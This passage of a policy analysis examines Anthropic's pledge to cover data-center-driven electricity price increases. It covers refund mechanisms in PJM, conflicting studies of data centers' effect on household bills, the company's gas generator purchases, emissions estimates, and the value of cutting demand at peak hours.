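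Anthropic could instead pay the utility a lump sum. This requires less work, but the money might stay with the utility's shareholders until the next rate review. A regulator could prevent that by requiring the utility to hold the payment in a separate account and pass it on with interest. In states where households choose their electricity supplier, the local utility may not sell them capacity, but it could still reduce the delivery charges that every household on its network pays.

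The regulator could also approve lower rates for other customers and a higher one for data centers. A tariff is binding, so the refund would not depend on Anthropic's goodwill. The tariff could apply to every large data center, so competitors would pay their share of the price increase that the data centers cause together. But changing rates can take many months, and the higher charge would often go first to Anthropic's landlord. It is probably best to start with bill credits and replace them with a tariff if the price effect is likely to last.

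### When the effect crosses state and utility borders

None of these methods works well across a whole market like PJM's. If a data center in Indiana raises the capacity price, Indiana's regulator can change the data center's rate but cannot order credits for households in Maryland or New Jersey. Maryland's regulator can order credits from Maryland utilities but cannot charge the data center. FERC oversees the regional market, but it declined to consider such effects in the PECO case.

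Anthropic could make a separate agreement with each utility in the region. That would take dozens of negotiations over amounts that might be only a few cents per household, and administrative costs could use up much of the money. Anthropic could instead donate to funds that help poorer households with their bills, which would be cheaper to run and might do more good. But a donation would not fulfill the pledge, because most of the people who paid the increase would get nothing back.

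Repaying the money through PJM, the grid operator, may work better. PJM already charges suppliers across the region for capacity, so it could credit them in the same proportions. As a partial precedent, PJM plans to credit customers with auction revenue from certain power plants it needs to keep open for reliability. FERC would probably have to approve a rule for distributing a voluntary refund.

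Even then, a credit to suppliers might not reach households, because a supplier that sells at a fixed price could keep it unless the state required otherwise. PJM's plan for an extra auction to fill the capacity shortfall has a similar limit. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reported that PJM believes the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts.

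States in the region have strong reasons to cooperate on this. The Joint Consumer Advocates told PJM that suppliers serving no data centers should not pay costs that data centers cause. According to Latham & Watkins, governors in the region and a White House council have urged PJM to charge the cost of new capacity to data centers that haven't obtained their own. Such a rule would prevent some future cost shifts but would not refund the higher prices that past auctions already set.

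### What Anthropic has disclosed

In its pledge, Anthropic gives no formula, names no experts, and reports no payment to consumers. The company could have made private arrangements with utilities, so the lack of a reported payment does not prove that it has paid nothing. But nobody can check an estimate or a refund from the pledge alone.

Any payment owed for the sites Anthropic has named may be small so far, because most of their planned capacity was not yet running in July 2026. But the amount could grow quickly as the sites open, and it may already include costs caused by forecasts of their demand. For others to check a payment, Anthropic would need to publish the prices with and without each data center, the area and years it counted, and its rule for dividing price effects that have more than one cause. It could do this without revealing what it pays for power.

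## Checking the estimates against what has happened to bills

In its reruns, the market monitor attributes billions of dollars a year of PJM's capacity costs to data centers. If utilities pass such costs on, household bills should eventually reflect them. Economists have looked for this effect in price records. Some found that data centers raised local prices, others found no clear effect, and one group found that data centers made electricity cheaper.

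### What households pay

The average US household paid 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, the latest full year in the Energy Information Administration's figures. Residential prices rose roughly 20% between 2021 and 2024, according to Rutgers' *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), and rose again in 2025.

Electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation through 2024. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) puts the average increase across all types of customers at 5.2% a year from 2021 to 2024, compared with 5.8% for core consumer prices. In 2025, household electricity prices rose faster than inflation. Several of the main studies use data that end in 2024 or earlier, so they don't cover that year or the ninefold jump in PJM's capacity price that took effect in June 2025.

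Some of the increase in electricity prices has causes other than data centers. California's prices rose nearly 40% from 2021 to 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, although the state added few data centers relative to its demand. In Virginia, where data centers use over 20% of the electricity, prices rose at about the average rate. Utilities are also replacing old lines and competing for scarce transformers, and a jump in gas prices raises bills almost everywhere.

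### State averages and local wholesale prices

*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle, is the best-known comparison of states. Between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest, while prices generally rose in states where demand shrank, according to the American Public Power Association. The likely reason is that utilities with growing demand could spread their fixed costs over more sales.

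But this pattern does not prove that new demand lowered prices, because companies prefer to build where power is cheap, and customers tend to use less or move away where it is expensive. The comparison also covers all growth in demand, from new homes and factories as well as data centers.

Bloomberg's 2025 analysis seemed to suggest the opposite. It compared wholesale prices at tens of thousands of places on the grid with the locations of data centers. Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025) reported Bloomberg's finding that some prices near data centers were up to 267% higher than five years earlier.

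That figure is the largest increase Bloomberg found, and it is for a single month. The comparison starts in 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand and gas was cheap, so prices would probably have risen in many of these places anyway. The figure is also for wholesale prices. In June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that household bills near large data centers had gone up by as much as 267%, but PolitiFact pointed out that Bloomberg had measured what utilities pay power producers.

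A 267% increase in the wholesale price would raise a household's bill by much less than 267%. If the wholesale price rose from $20 to $73.40 per megawatt-hour, and a utility bought all its power at the new price and passed on the whole increase, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours would pay $48 more that month. A 267% increase in the average household's $155.70 bill would be $416.

### Studies that try to isolate the effect of data centers

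To measure how data centers affected electricity prices, a researcher needs a reason for the centers' locations that is unrelated to those prices. Watten and colleagues used the 1947 plan for interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow highways, and data centers need fiber, so states with more planned highway later attracted more data centers. The researchers assumed that, after adjusting for each state's population and economic output, the plan could affect today's electricity prices only through data centers.

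Using data for 2015 to 2024, they estimated that doubling data center capacity lowers household prices by 3.5%, although on the logarithmic scale they used, an exact doubling corresponds to a drop of about 2.4%. The effect was half as large for 2019 to 2024 alone. They found no immediate effect, which suggests that any savings take years to appear.

The highway plan is the study's weak point. States with long highways may also differ in land area, climate or the cost of building power lines. Researchers usually deal with such differences by comparing each state only with itself over time, but that is impossible here because the 1947 plan never changes. When the researchers dropped the highway method and compared each state with itself, the estimated reduction was only about a tenth as large. The plan is also a somewhat weak predictor of where data centers are located. A statistical test designed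 for that problem still ruled out a price increase, but the plausible range for the reduction was 1.4% to 12.1%.

Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026), in *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied individual utilities' territories after the AI boom began, using a shift-share design, which here combined the national surge in data center investment with where fiber was already in the ground. If prices rose more in places that existing fiber made attractive to data centers, the new data centers are a likely cause. They estimated that ten additional data centers raised prices by 13% and that a single very large one raised them by 4%. Households saw larger increases than businesses.

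*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for US counties from 1995 to 2020. It combined each county's distance from long-distance fiber and its college population in 1980 with the growth of data centers abroad, which should not depend on local electricity prices in the US. Prices rose more in counties with more data center growth, but the effect almost disappeared in comparisons between counties in the same state.

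That second comparison removes statewide causes such as wildfire costs, but it may also remove part of the effect they wanted to measure, because a utility that charges the same rates across many counties spreads a data center's costs across all of them. In a revised version with different measures of access to fiber, Alvarez and colleagues again found higher electricity prices, which appeared after the gains in employment.

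Yue and Zeng, at Georgia Tech, compared electricity price changes in places where a data center had arrived with changes in places without one. Prices rose by about 5% in areas where they could measure the effect cleanly, according to Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*. Alvarez and colleagues object that companies choose places they expect to grow, so prices there might have risen anyway. Rutgers concluded in June 2026 that data centers were mostly not raising household bills yet.

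*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), by a group working with the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses an hourly model of the country's fuel-burning power plants to calculate which plants would still have run without data centers' demand. It estimates that data centers raised wholesale energy prices by 2% to 6% nationally between 2021 and 2025. In the region that includes northern Virginia, the increase was about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10%. Texas has the second-largest concentration of data centers, but the increase there was less than $1, probably because developers have built so much new supply in the state.

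This model doesn't depend on old highways or fiber, but the researchers had to guess how close to full power data centers run. They also assumed that the flow of power between regions would have stayed the same. Their estimate covers only energy prices, not capacity prices, which rose far more in PJM.

### Who paid for the research

Two of the highway study's three researchers work at EPRI, a nonprofit funded largely by electric utilities, and the third works at Watershed, a climate software company. Utilities earn more when demand grows, so they have an interest in the finding that this growth lowers bills. The paper is still useful because readers can inspect its methods and the researchers warn that supply shortages could reverse the result.

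E3 conducted its review, which found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers, for a sponsor. The report's disclaimer mentions the sponsor's "individual members", which suggests a trade association or similar group. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026), a literature review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. Google is one of the largest builders of data centers.

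### Why the findings differ

| Study | Places and years | Price measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser and colleagues | States, 2019–2024 | Retail | Real prices fell where demand grew fastest |
| Watten and colleagues | States, 2015–2024 | Household | About 3.5% lower when data center capacity doubles |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties, 1995–2020 | Retail | Higher, but no clear effect within states |
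| Scalera and colleagues | Utility territories, after the AI boom began | Retail | 13% higher with ten more data centers |
| Yue and Zeng, in Georgia Tech | Places before and after a data center arrived | Retail | About 5% higher |
| Kay and colleagues | Grid regions, 2021–2025 | Wholesale energy | 2% to 6% higher |

Wholesale energy prices can rise while household prices fall, because energy is only part of the bill. A later version of the Dallas study includes a formula for when this happens. If a data center needs no new equipment, it lowers other customers' bills only if

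s ≥ (1 + d) / (1 + d + η),

where s is the share of the bill that covers fixed costs, d is the growth in electricity sales, and η is the percentage by which supply grows when the wholesale price rises 1%.

Suppose fixed costs make up half of the average price of 17.30 cents, and data centers increase sales by 5%. Spreading the fixed costs over more sales saves each customer 0.41 cents per kilowatt-hour. If plenty of plants are idle and η is 2, the wholesale price rises 2.5%, which adds 0.22 cents, and the household saves $1.76 a month. If supply is tight and η is 0.8, the wholesale price rises 6.25%, which adds 0.54 cents, and the household pays $1.16 more a month.

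Kay and colleagues calculated that new demand would lower bills in the median region only if fixed costs made up at least 56% of the bill. They put energy at roughly half of the retail price nationally, so fixed costs would be below that threshold in many places. The formula fits wholesale markets best. Where one utility owns the plants, customers pay the average cost of fuel, so running an expensive plant for a few hours affects their bills less.

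The Dallas group concluded that paying for grid upgrades might not be enough to protect other customers, and that data centers might also need to pay those customers. Anthropic would be making such payments if it covered price effects as promised.

Retail prices also respond slowly, because regulated rates change only every few years and some households have fixed-price contracts. If energy is half the bill, the 2% to 6% rise in wholesale prices would eventually add 1% to 3% to the average bill, or $1.56 to $4.67 a month. A study that stops in 2024 would measure only part of that increase.

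State averages can also hide local increases. Suppose a utility that serves one-tenth of a state's households raises prices by 13% because of data centers, while prices elsewhere in the state fall by 2%. The state average falls by 0.5%. Comparisons between states can also miss costs that cross state borders. If data centers in Virginia raise prices across PJM, Maryland's prices rise too, which makes Virginia look less unusual. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighboring states, but the highway plan was far too weak a predictor there to give a useful answer.

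Spare capacity may be the most important difference for the years ahead. *AI for AI*, a September 2026 paper on electricity markets, points out that the highway study covers a period of modest growth, when existing plants were underused. The paper estimates that the growth projected by Texas's grid operator would roughly double the average wholesale price there within a decade if no new supply were added. New plants would limit the increase, but an investor who already owns several has less reason to build another, because a new plant would lower the price that all of them earn.

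These explanations don't account for why Watten and colleagues found that households gained more than businesses, while Scalera and colleagues found that households lost more. Both groups say they measured cause and effect. The evidence is strongest for the claim that data centers have raised wholesale prices where supply is tight. It is weaker on whether the average American household had paid more because of them by 2024.

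### What forecasts say about 2030

ICF (2025) projected that household rates at a sample of utilities would rise by 15% to 40% by 2030. *Rigorously Modeling Electric Demand's Enormous Growth* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2025) gives 2025 as the starting point. A household with the average bill would then pay $179 to $218 a month. The increase is equivalent to 2.8% to 7% a year, which could be little more than ordinary inflation at the low end but would be well above it at the high end.

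The projection assumes that US electricity demand will be 25% higher in 2030 than in 2023, and peak demand 14% higher. According to Utility Dive, the main near-term causes of that growth are AI data centers, new factories, and oil and gas companies switching equipment to electricity. The 15% to 40% range is the total change in rates from all causes, not just data centers. It covers selected utilities and is not a national average.

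Goldman Sachs forecast that building AI infrastructure would raise electricity costs by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and by another 3% by 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Together, these increases would add about $14 to the average monthly bill.

Other forecasts are for wholesale prices, and readers can easily mistake them for forecasts of bills. TechRadar's *Get ready for more bill rises* reports a projection that wholesale costs could rise by up to 57% in the worst-affected regions by 2030, but its summary describes this as an increase in energy bills. In the Dallas group's model, wholesale prices rise 20% by 2028 if construction is moderate and 50% if companies build everything they have proposed and run it constantly. If wholesale costs make up half the retail price, those increases would raise bills by about 10% and 25%.

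*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $14.76 a month for a household using 900 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. The increase was 0.92 cents if new gas plants could be built near the data centers, and 1.87 cents if the data centers did not share transmission costs.

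The wholesale part is about $11 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times what Kay and colleagues found for Texas up to 2025. The models differ, and many of the projects may never open, but the gap shows that past low prices could quickly become a poor guide to future prices. If the Texas estimate is about right, a company that paid for all the lines and substations but nothing else would leave households to pay about two-thirds of the increase.

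### What a bill can show about the February pledge

Suppose a household's monthly bill rises from $150 to $162. Of the $12 increase, $6 comes from fuel costs, $4 from replacing old power lines, and $2 from data centers. Anthropic's share of that $2 is ten cents. If Anthropic refunds the ten cents, it has kept its promise to this household, even though the bill is still $11.90 higher than before.

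Suppose fuel costs fall by $6 instead, while the other costs rise as before. The household's bill stays at $150, but it would have been $149.90 without Anthropic's data centers, so Anthropic has broken its promise if it refunds nothing.

Statistical studies cannot detect an effect as small as ten cents a month, which is less than 0.1% of the average bill. The range in the highway study runs from about $2 to $19 a month. Anthropic also could not rely on that study to argue that it owes nothing, because an average across states from 2015 to 2024 is a poor guide to how a new data center will affect prices in Niagara County in 2027, when the region may have much less spare capacity.

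## Bringing new power generation online

Anthropic promised to cover price increases only until new generation is running, so the definition of new generation matters. A new plant can prevent the increase if it adds supply where and when it is needed, but if Anthropic counts a plant that would have run anyway, it could stop paying while households still face higher prices.

### What new supply has to do

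A new plant can protect other customers only if it is in the same market as the data center. The Texas grid has few links to the rest of the country, so a wind farm there cannot hold down prices in Niagara County. Location can also matter within a market, because overloaded lines can keep cheap power from reaching the customers who need it.

The plant also has to be available when the region is closest to running short, since those hours largely determine how much capacity the grid operator buys. And it has to be running by the time the data center opens. If a data center opens in 2027 and its power plant in 2030, other customers face three years of tighter supply, and Anthropic would need to repay them in the meantime.

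The hardest thing to check is whether the supply is net-new. Suppose a developer already has permits, turbines and a loan for a 500-megawatt plant when Anthropic agrees to buy its power. The plant would have opened anyway, so Anthropic has only taken its output from other buyers. If the bank had instead refused to lend until Anthropic signed, the contract would have added 500 megawatts. An auditor could read the terms of the loan and compare the date of the contract with the date of the decision to build.

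Keeping an old plant open can also count. S&P Global finds that since the start of 2023, owners have delayed or avoided retiring more than 37 gigawatts (GW) of coal capacity, sometimes by planning to convert plants to gas. Nuclear restarts and upgrades should add only about 3 GW. A company that paid to keep a coal plant running might protect other people from higher bills, but the plant would keep polluting.

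### Why yearly totals can mislead

Anthropic said the new generation would "match" its data centers' needs but did not say over what period. Over a year, a data center that constantly uses 100 megawatts would consume 876,000 megawatt-hours, the same amount a 400-megawatt solar farm would produce if it averaged a quarter of its rated output.

| Time | Solar output | Data center use | Net effect on the grid |
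|---|---|---|---|
| Noon in June | 340 MW | 100 MW | 240 MW more supply |
| 6 p.m. in July | 160 MW | 100 MW | 60 MW more supply |
| 7 p.m. in January | 0 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW more demand |
| Whole year | 876,000 MWh | 876,000 MWh | None |

The yearly totals match exactly. But if the region had only 50 megawatts to spare on that January evening, it is now 50 megawatts short. The grid operator has to buy more capacity, which can raise the price for everyone. The solar farm will lower energy prices on sunny afternoons, but those savings may not make up for the higher capacity price.

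A 100-megawatt battery that lasts four hours would cover the January evening, but not a cold spell that keeps demand high from before dawn until late at night, with little sun to recharge the battery. Running the data center through a 15-hour night would take 1,500 megawatt-hours of storage and a somewhat larger solar farm, because batteries lose some of the energy they store.

Grid operators that run capacity auctions already deal with this problem by crediting each plant with only the part of its rated output that they expect to have during a shortage. If the operator credited this solar farm at 10%, the farm would count as 40 megawatts, leaving 60 megawatts of the data center's demand, plus a reserve, uncovered. Anthropic could use the same credits to show that it had matched its demand at the peak.

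### Comparing the options

| Option | Speed | Cost | Effect on other customers' bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas with no grid connection | About two years or more, less if the machines are already on order | About $5 billion per GW of computers, plus fuel | Little effect through the power market, but it adds to gas demand |
| New gas plant on the grid | Often more than five years | About $2.4 billion per GW of generation, plus grid upgrades and fuel | Can cancel the price effect if it is nearby and opens in time |
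| Solar or wind with batteries | Often under two years to build, after a wait for a grid connection | More to build, but no fuel | Lowers energy prices, but may not cover long shortages |
| Power from an existing plant | Almost immediate | The contract price | Leaves less supply for everyone else |

The cost of on-site gas comes from *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The figure for a grid plant follows from Moody's estimates. The two are not directly comparable, because a gigawatt of computers needs more than a gigawatt of power once cooling is included, and a plant without grid backup needs spare generators.

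AI companies accept the extra cost because waiting is more expensive. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of computing can earn $100 billion a year, enough to pay for its power plant in 20 days. That looks too optimistic for Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. If it was using about 3 GW on average, it earned roughly $11 billion a year per gigawatt, and paying for the plant would take more than five months of revenue. Even so, opening a data center two years early would be worth far more than the plant costs.

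Solar with batteries could be cheaper than on-site gas in the long run. If solar panels cost $1.2 million per megawatt and storage costs $200,000 per megawatt-hour, the solar farm and 15-hour battery in the example would cost about $780 million. An on-site gas plant for the same data center would cost roughly $370 million and burn about $32 million of gas a year. Ignoring interest, the solar project would take about 13 years to become the cheaper option, and the data center would still need another source of power during a week with little sun.

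S&P Global expects 55 to 65 GW of new gas capacity on the US grid between 2025 and 2030, about double its forecast from before the data center boom but still less than the country needs. Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of energy, told an industry audience that new nuclear plants would take another 10 years and that supply chain bottlenecks made it risky to rely only on gas. According to The Information, Corio favored a mix that included wind, solar and a new type of battery that can run for 100 hours.

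Buying power from an existing plant is fast because nothing has to be built, but it adds no generating capacity. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099-megawatt gas plant and a 760-megawatt data center in Freestone County. When the data center runs at full power, the plant has only 339 megawatts left for the grid. As a safeguard, Texas lets the grid operator order the plant to send its full output to the grid within 30 minutes during a shortage, and the data center must then cut its use or switch to backup power. This helps prevent blackouts, but outside shortages other customers still have to replace up to 760 megawatts with power from more expensive plants.

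### When an on-site plant still depends on the grid

An on-site plant protects other customers best when the data center has no grid connection. Many sites have one, and the larger it is, the less protection other customers get. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 1,000-megawatt data center with 1,200 megawatts of its own generation. If it can also import 1,000 megawatts, the grid may have to supply the whole data center when the plant fails, possibly on the hottest day of the year. The utility has to keep lines and power plants ready for that day, even if the data center buys almost no electricity the rest of the time. If imports are limited to 250 megawatts, the utility has much less to prepare for, but when the plant fails, the data center must shut down most of its computers or have other backup.

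Many developers also plan to use on-site gas only until the utility can connect them. The generators then become backup, as happened at SpaceX's first Colossus data center in Memphis. Used this way, on-site gas delays the effect on other customers but doesn't prevent it. If Anthropic did this, it should count the idle generators as matching supply only if it agreed to run them when the grid was short of power. Without that agreement, it would owe customers for the price effect from the day the data center moved to the grid.

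### What Anthropic has bought

Anthropic's largest known power purchase is for gas generators. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that the company agreed in late September to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of generators. OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, had ordered them from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR but instead took over the orders and the installation work. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) calls it the largest purchase of power generation equipment by an AI company.

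The newspaper attributed the size of the order to one unnamed person, and both companies declined to comment. The report has some support. OnePWR's financial adviser, Piper Sandler, lists a $3.4 billion sale to an unnamed AI lab, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026). The adviser's notice does not give the capacity.

Anthropic already had other gas projects under way. Holbrook and colleagues report a deal for 300 to 500 megawatts with Enchanted Rock, which makes small gas generators, and more than 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation at a Texas campus that Google is helping to guarantee. Some of the Caterpillar machines may be for that campus, so adding the three figures could count the same power twice.

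If Anthropic kept a fifth of the 1.7 GW in reserve and its buildings needed as much overhead power as Hut 8's in Louisiana, the generators could run about 1 GW of computers. That is more than the combined size of the three sites Anthropic has named, but those sites have grid connections, and nobody has disclosed where the generators will go. A gas plant at a new off-grid campus would supply only that campus, not the customers who share a grid with the data center in Niagara County. Anthropic would be counting the same supply twice if it claimed that the plant matched the demand at both sites.

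It is also debatable whether the generators are net-new. Caterpillar had the orders for them before Anthropic was involved. If OnePWR could not have paid for them and no one else wanted them, they would not have come online without Anthropic's money. But Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 GW of firm orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026 alone. With that much demand, another AI company would probably have bought the generators. If that company now connects a data center to the grid instead, Anthropic has reduced its own demand on the grid but not the industry's.

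Anthropic's only publicly disclosed commitments to renewable power are in Norway and Canada, according to Better Data Center Project. These may reduce emissions, but they cannot lower bills for the American consumers the February pledge is meant to protect. Anthropic may also have unannounced contracts.

### Fuel costs and long contracts

Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026) points to a section on power and fuel in the October prospectus, where Anthropic told investors that some planned data centers will rely on their own gas plants. The company's main concern there was whether pipelines could deliver enough gas. The amended filing of 2 November repeats this warning and adds that new power plants, lines and grid connections can take years.

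Anthropic pays for the fuel at these sites, with no cap on the price. If the 1.7 GW of generators ran at 60% of their combined rating and burned 9 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour, they would use about 80 million MMBtu a year. At $4 per MMBtu, the gas would cost about $320 million a year, and each $1 increase in the price would add about $80 million. This arrangement protects households, because a regulated utility would usually pass higher fuel costs on to all its customers.

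Payments under the 20-year power and data center agreements rise every year. The agreements also include take-or-pay terms, under which Anthropic pays for computing even if it doesn't use it. Global Data Center Hub argues that developers could not finance the new power without such terms, because lenders want a customer who will pay for decades. It also notes that the power contracts will outlast several generations of chips.

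If Anthropic ran into financial trouble, the owners and lenders of an off-grid plant would bear most of the loss. This is better for households than having a utility build the plant for Anthropic, because the utility could later charge all its customers for it. Households would again be at risk if a utility bought the unwanted plant and asked its regulator to let it recover the price from customers.

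### How on-site gas affects people elsewhere

An off-grid data center still competes with other buyers for gas. The 1.7 GW of generators would use only about 0.25% of the gas the United States consumes. But at the same rate of use, the 75 GW of generators ordered for on-site power would use roughly 10% of US consumption.

Any increase in gas prices would also raise electricity bills. If on-site plants pushed up the price of gas by 10 cents a unit, fuel for a power plant that burns 8 units per megawatt-hour would cost another 80 cents per megawatt-hour. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month could pay 72 cents more, and households that heat with gas would also pay more for heating. Drillers can produce more gas in response, which should limit the increase, but extra gas helps little where pipelines are full.

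Anthropic's estimate of its price effects should include its share of this increase, even at a site with no grid connection, because households lose the same amount either way.

On-site plants may also delay new supply for the grid if they take turbines that utilities need, though the effect is hard to estimate. Many data centers use engines smaller than the turbines in a large power plant, and Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large off-grid orders, up from 12 a year earlier. Those orders probably encourage factories to expand. But every project needs workers, and labor shortages are getting worse.

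The people who live near the plant are the most directly harmed. Better Data Center Project estimates that 80% of the on-site capacity planned for Anthropic consists of engines and simple turbines. These burn more gas and emit more pollution per unit of electricity than a modern combined-cycle plant, which uses its exhaust heat to generate more electricity. Companies often choose engines and simple turbines because they are faster to install.

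Air permits limit some of this pollution. A simple gas plant usually needs a full federal review, which can add years, if running at full power all year would produce more than 250 tons of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. Developers can avoid the review by accepting a binding limit on fuel or operating hours. They can also choose a more lenient state. Mississippi classed turbines for SpaceX's second Colossus data center as temporary, which allowed them to run for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines, and a lawsuit over the temporary exemption continues.

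Anthropic's decision to rent computing from SpaceX drew criticism for this reason. Joshi (2026), in *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all*, blamed the worst effects of data center growth on "panic and impatience". After the generator purchase, the campaign group Climate Power claimed in *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) that Anthropic's air pollution footprint had overtaken that of SpaceX and its AI unit. It based the ranking on its own tracker. The comparison is shaky while no one outside the deal knows where the Caterpillar generators will run or what pollution controls they will have. Even so, a large gas plant near homes can harm people's health without changing their electricity bills, and a bill credit would not make up for that harm.

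### Estimated emissions in 2028

Better Data Center Project estimates that Anthropic's US data centers will get about 87% of their power from gas and 11% from coal in 2028. It puts their carbon dioxide emissions that year at 17 to 38 million tonnes, with a middle estimate of 32 million. The middle estimate is slightly more than all the power plants in California emitted in 2024 and about 2% of emissions from the US power sector.

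The group started with the 5.9 to 9.6 GW of contracted capacity that it could link to particular sites. For sites that will have their own gas plants, it counted those plants' emissions. For the rest, it asked which plants on the local grid would increase their output to meet the new demand. It assumed that without new renewable contracts these would be almost entirely gas and coal plants, since wind, solar and nuclear plants usually already produce as much as they can.

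That is a sensible way to estimate the effect of new demand in 2028. It becomes less reliable further ahead, because higher prices can lead developers to build additional solar farms and batteries. The method also makes some of the group's comparisons unfair. The group compares Anthropic's emissions with the combined total of about 33 million tonnes for Google, Microsoft and Meta, but those companies' figures use the average emissions of each local grid, including its wind, solar and nuclear power. Applying the US average to Anthropic's electricity would reduce the middle estimate to about 23 million tonnes.

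The estimate also depends on how much power the data centers use. Dividing the emissions by the group's figure for carbon per megawatt-hour implies an average demand of about 4 GW at the low end, 7.7 GW in the middle and 9 GW at the high end. If Anthropic's sites used only half of the 9.6 GW, as Smith and colleagues found for data centers generally, emissions would be about 20 million tonnes. Anthropic has had more demand from customers than its computers could serve, so its use could well be higher. Construction delays would lower the total for 2028, while including the contracted capacity that the group could not link to a site would raise it.

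Most of this power is for sites that Amazon, SpaceX and others built, so the figures are for all of Anthropic's computing, not just the data centers the February pledge covers.

### Anthropic's position on energy sources

Anthropic has consistently argued for more energy from several sources. In its July 2025 policy paper, it asked the government to speed up permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear plants. That month, when Amodei spoke at an energy summit in Pennsylvania, the company issued a statement calling for "reliable, abundant energy sources". On its infrastructure policy page, which Better Data Center Project quotes, Anthropic says it is working to "broaden our energy mix with geothermal, wind, solar, and emerging technologies".

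The company has given no date or number of megawatts for that broader mix. Worland notes that Anthropic is relying on gas for its coming data centers without saying much about the consequences for the climate. In the February pledge, Anthropic promises to address environmental impacts, but its only example is cooling that uses less water. The pledge includes no preference for any source of power, so Anthropic could keep its promise on electricity prices using gas alone.

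## Cutting data centers' power use at peak demand

A data center can partly substitute for a new power plant by cutting its power use in the few hours of the year when the grid is closest to running short, as long as the grid operator knows in advance that it will.

### Why a few hours decide what gets built

Utilities build enough lines and power plants to meet the hour of highest demand, so much of this equipment is idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, found that average demand in 22 large US grid regions was about 53% of the peak.

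Cutting power use at peak demand is therefore worth far more than the electricity it saves. Suppose a 100-megawatt data center in PJM reduces its use by 25 megawatts for 100 hours a year. At PJM's average energy price in the first half of 2026, the 2,500 megawatt-hours saved are worth about $180,000. If PJM also buys 25 megawatts less capacity, at $325 per megawatt per day, it saves about $3 million a year. If the cut instead lets a utility avoid building 25 megawatts of new generation, it saves about $60 million at the price implied by Moody's figures.

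### How a data center makes a cut

The quickest method is to lower the power limit on each AI chip, which slows the chip down but loses no work. The operator can also pause a training run after saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can later resume. Pausing saves more power, but the chips produce nothing until they restart. Both methods reduce the amount of computing the operator can do, and neither directly affects the neighbors.

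Chatbot users will not wait three hours for an answer, so the operator has to send their requests to another data center. That data center needs spare chips and will use more power, so the move helps only if the grid there has more spare capacity.

Batteries let the computers keep running at full speed. At $200,000 per megawatt-hour, the storage price used earlier, a battery that can supply 25 megawatts for four hours costs $20 million. It has to recharge, preferably overnight, when demand is low.

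Most large data centers already have backup generators, usually diesel. Running them for a few dozen hours costs little beyond fuel and maintenance, but people nearby breathe the exhaust. In an area with many data centers, the generators might all start on the same hot afternoon, when the air may already be bad. Norris and colleagues note that pollution concerns and regulations have limited this use of generators. A generator that is already running to relieve the grid also can't serve as backup if something else fails.

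### The Duke study

Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand the existing grid could serve if the new customers briefly cut their use when needed. They took hourly records from 2016 to 2024 for regions that together account for about 95% of US peak demand and added the same amount of new demand to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded the region's highest summer or winter peak on record, they assumed the new customers would cut their use by the excess. They then increased the new demand until the cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity the new customers could use in a year.

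| Share of yearly electricity given up | New demand the grid could serve | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Even the smallest result is well above the 50 gigawatts that Anthropic says US AI will need. Giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity is the same as switching off completely for 22 hours.

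The study's biggest gap is transmission. A region may have enough power plants for a new data center but no line that can carry the power to it, and the researchers warn that their totals don't estimate how much new demand could connect. They also ignored how long plants take to start. The study may understate the capacity for new demand in some places because it did not count the reserves that grid operators keep above the highest past peak. Ordinary growth in demand and plant closures since 2024 will have used up some of that capacity.

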